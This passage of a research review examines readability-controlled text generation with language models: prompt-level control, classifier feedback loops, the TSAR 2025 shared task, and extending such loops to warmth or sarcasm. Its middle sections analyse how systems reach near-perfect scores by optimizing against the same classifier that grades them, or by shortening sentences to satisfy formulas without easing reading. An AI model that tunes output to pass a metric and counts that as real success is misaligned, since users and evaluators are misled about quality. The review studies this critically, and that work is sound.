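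Naming a reading level in the prompt had little effect on Llama 2. Its error was 2.76, only slightly below the error of about 2.9 that a model would get by always writing halfway between B1 and B2. Its stories still scored well for fluency and for following the plot.

The GPT-4 figures are limited by the accuracy of the scorer, which explained 80% of the variation in human-assigned levels. If the six levels were equally common in its test texts, the scorer's squared error would be about 0.58, as large as GPT-4's error with the simplest prompt. When 13 volunteers compared pairs of stories, they agreed with the scorer more often as the difference in scores grew. Malik and colleagues estimate from this that people can't notice differences smaller than about half a level. Much of GPT-4's remaining error may therefore not matter to readers.

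More detail in the prompt doesn't always help, however. Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps (2025, *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Text Simplification, Accessibility and Readability*) found that highlighting the jargon in a prompt didn't consistently improve simplified medical texts.

### Detailed prompts and feedback together

The same workshop ran a competition that tested both approaches on newer models. Twenty teams simplified English texts to level A2 or B1, and a trained classifier assigned a level to each result (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification*).

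*Archaeology at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Roșcan and Nisioi, 2025) provides the fair comparison that the closed-loop paper lacks. It gave Llama 3.1 8B detailed prompts about vocabulary, sentence length and grammar. In one version, the model had a single try. In the other, it had up to five tries, with the classifier checking each text and the program telling the model only that the text was "TOO COMPLEX" or "TOO SIMPLE". The root-mean-square error was 0.561 with a single try and 0.255 with feedback. If no text was more than one level off, the share of texts at the wrong level fell from about 31% to 7%. With the same loop, Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.122.

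Three entries had an error of exactly zero. They generated many versions of each text, up to 120 in one case, and used automatic level ratings to help choose the best. At least two of them used the competition's own classifier for this. The same classifier gave an error of about 0.6 for experienced teachers who simplified the same kind of texts by hand. The teachers may have missed some levels, but it's unlikely that the programs' A2 English was perfect. An error of zero shows that the classifier's rating matched the target level for every text, and programs that could check their texts with the classifier had a large advantage over teachers who couldn't.

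### Easier for the formula but not for the reader

The closed-loop program has the same advantage, since it edits a text until it passes and then counts the pass as a success. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues acknowledge that their hit rates are "close to tautological" as a claim about difficulty.

Readability formulas are easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Three of the four contain the average number of words per sentence, with weights of 0.39, 0.50 and 0.40. Cutting one word from the average sentence therefore lowers the grade by about

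(0.39 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.32

and the fourth formula adds a little more. In the invented run, splitting the original sentences from 22 words to 14 would lower the grade from 12.5 to 9.7 without changing a single word. That moves the passage from Level 4 to Level 2. But a reader who doesn't know what "photosynthetic" or "symbiosis" means is no better off, and the splits may remove words such as "because" that show how the ideas are connected.

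Trained classifiers can also miss problems in the writing. In Roșcan and Nisioi's experiment, Kimi K2 had a lower error than Llama 3.1 8B, but its texts were choppy and repetitive, and the researchers judged Llama's to be better. When corrected repeatedly, a model with only 1 billion parameters cut whole paragraphs to a sentence or two. These are the researchers' own impressions.

The same weakness leads automatic scorers to reward unnecessary difficulty at the top of the scale. Malik and colleagues note that excellent C2 writing can be simple to read, but the scorers tend to favor long sentences and obscure words. One of GPT-4's C1 stories describes a child's toy truck as "a striking vermilion".

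An independent check would help most here, such as having language learners read the original and edited passages and answer questions about them. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such a test of the closed loop, or repeated the loop with this year's leading models.

### A loop for warmth or sarcasm

No formula measures warmth or sarcasm, so measuring them would require a trained scorer or a judge model. The loop would then revise the text to fit the resulting scores, even when those scores were wrong.

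Compressed ratings would be especially harmful. Suppose a judge rates warmth from 1 to 7 but moves only 0.4 points away from the middle for every real point:

rating = 4 + 0.4 × (true warmth − 4)

If a user asks for a 5, the loop won't accept a text until its true warmth reaches 6.5. If the user asks for a 6, the text would need a warmth of 9, which doesn't exist, so the model would keep adding endearments until it ran out of rounds. A compressed scale makes texts look too weak when an experimenter only measures them, but using it in a loop makes the texts themselves too strong. The anger classifier in the study by Diallo and colleagues, whose scores barely changed when readers saw a clear rise in anger, would cause this problem.

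Random errors cause a different problem. Because the loop stops at the first passing score, a text that misses the target can pass by chance if it is rated enough times. For example, a text might have a true sarcasm level of 3 when the target is 5, and the judge's errors might have a standard deviation of 1. If the program accepts any rating from 4.5 to 5.5, the text has a 6% chance of passing each check. Over the first check and five rounds of edits that leave its sarcasm unchanged, its chance of passing at least once is about 31%. Averaging several ratings at each check would reduce this risk.

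The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Riera Machin, Nohejl and Watanabe found that prompt wording strongly affected how well models assigned CEFR levels to single words.

In the competition, the Uniandes team used a judge model to give feedback after each attempt, and the organisers scored the results with a separate classifier. Two of the team's runs had errors of only about 0.2, although a third had 0.51. Another team had judge models choose among many versions and achieved errors of 0.16 and 0.19. These results are more convincing than the zeros because the judge that guided the texts did not also score them.

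Reading level is easier to judge than sarcasm because the CEFR levels have published descriptions and many labelled examples for a judge to draw on. For sarcasm, someone would first have to collect texts that readers agree are slightly, fairly and extremely sarcastic, then check that the judge's scores for the three groups are far enough apart.
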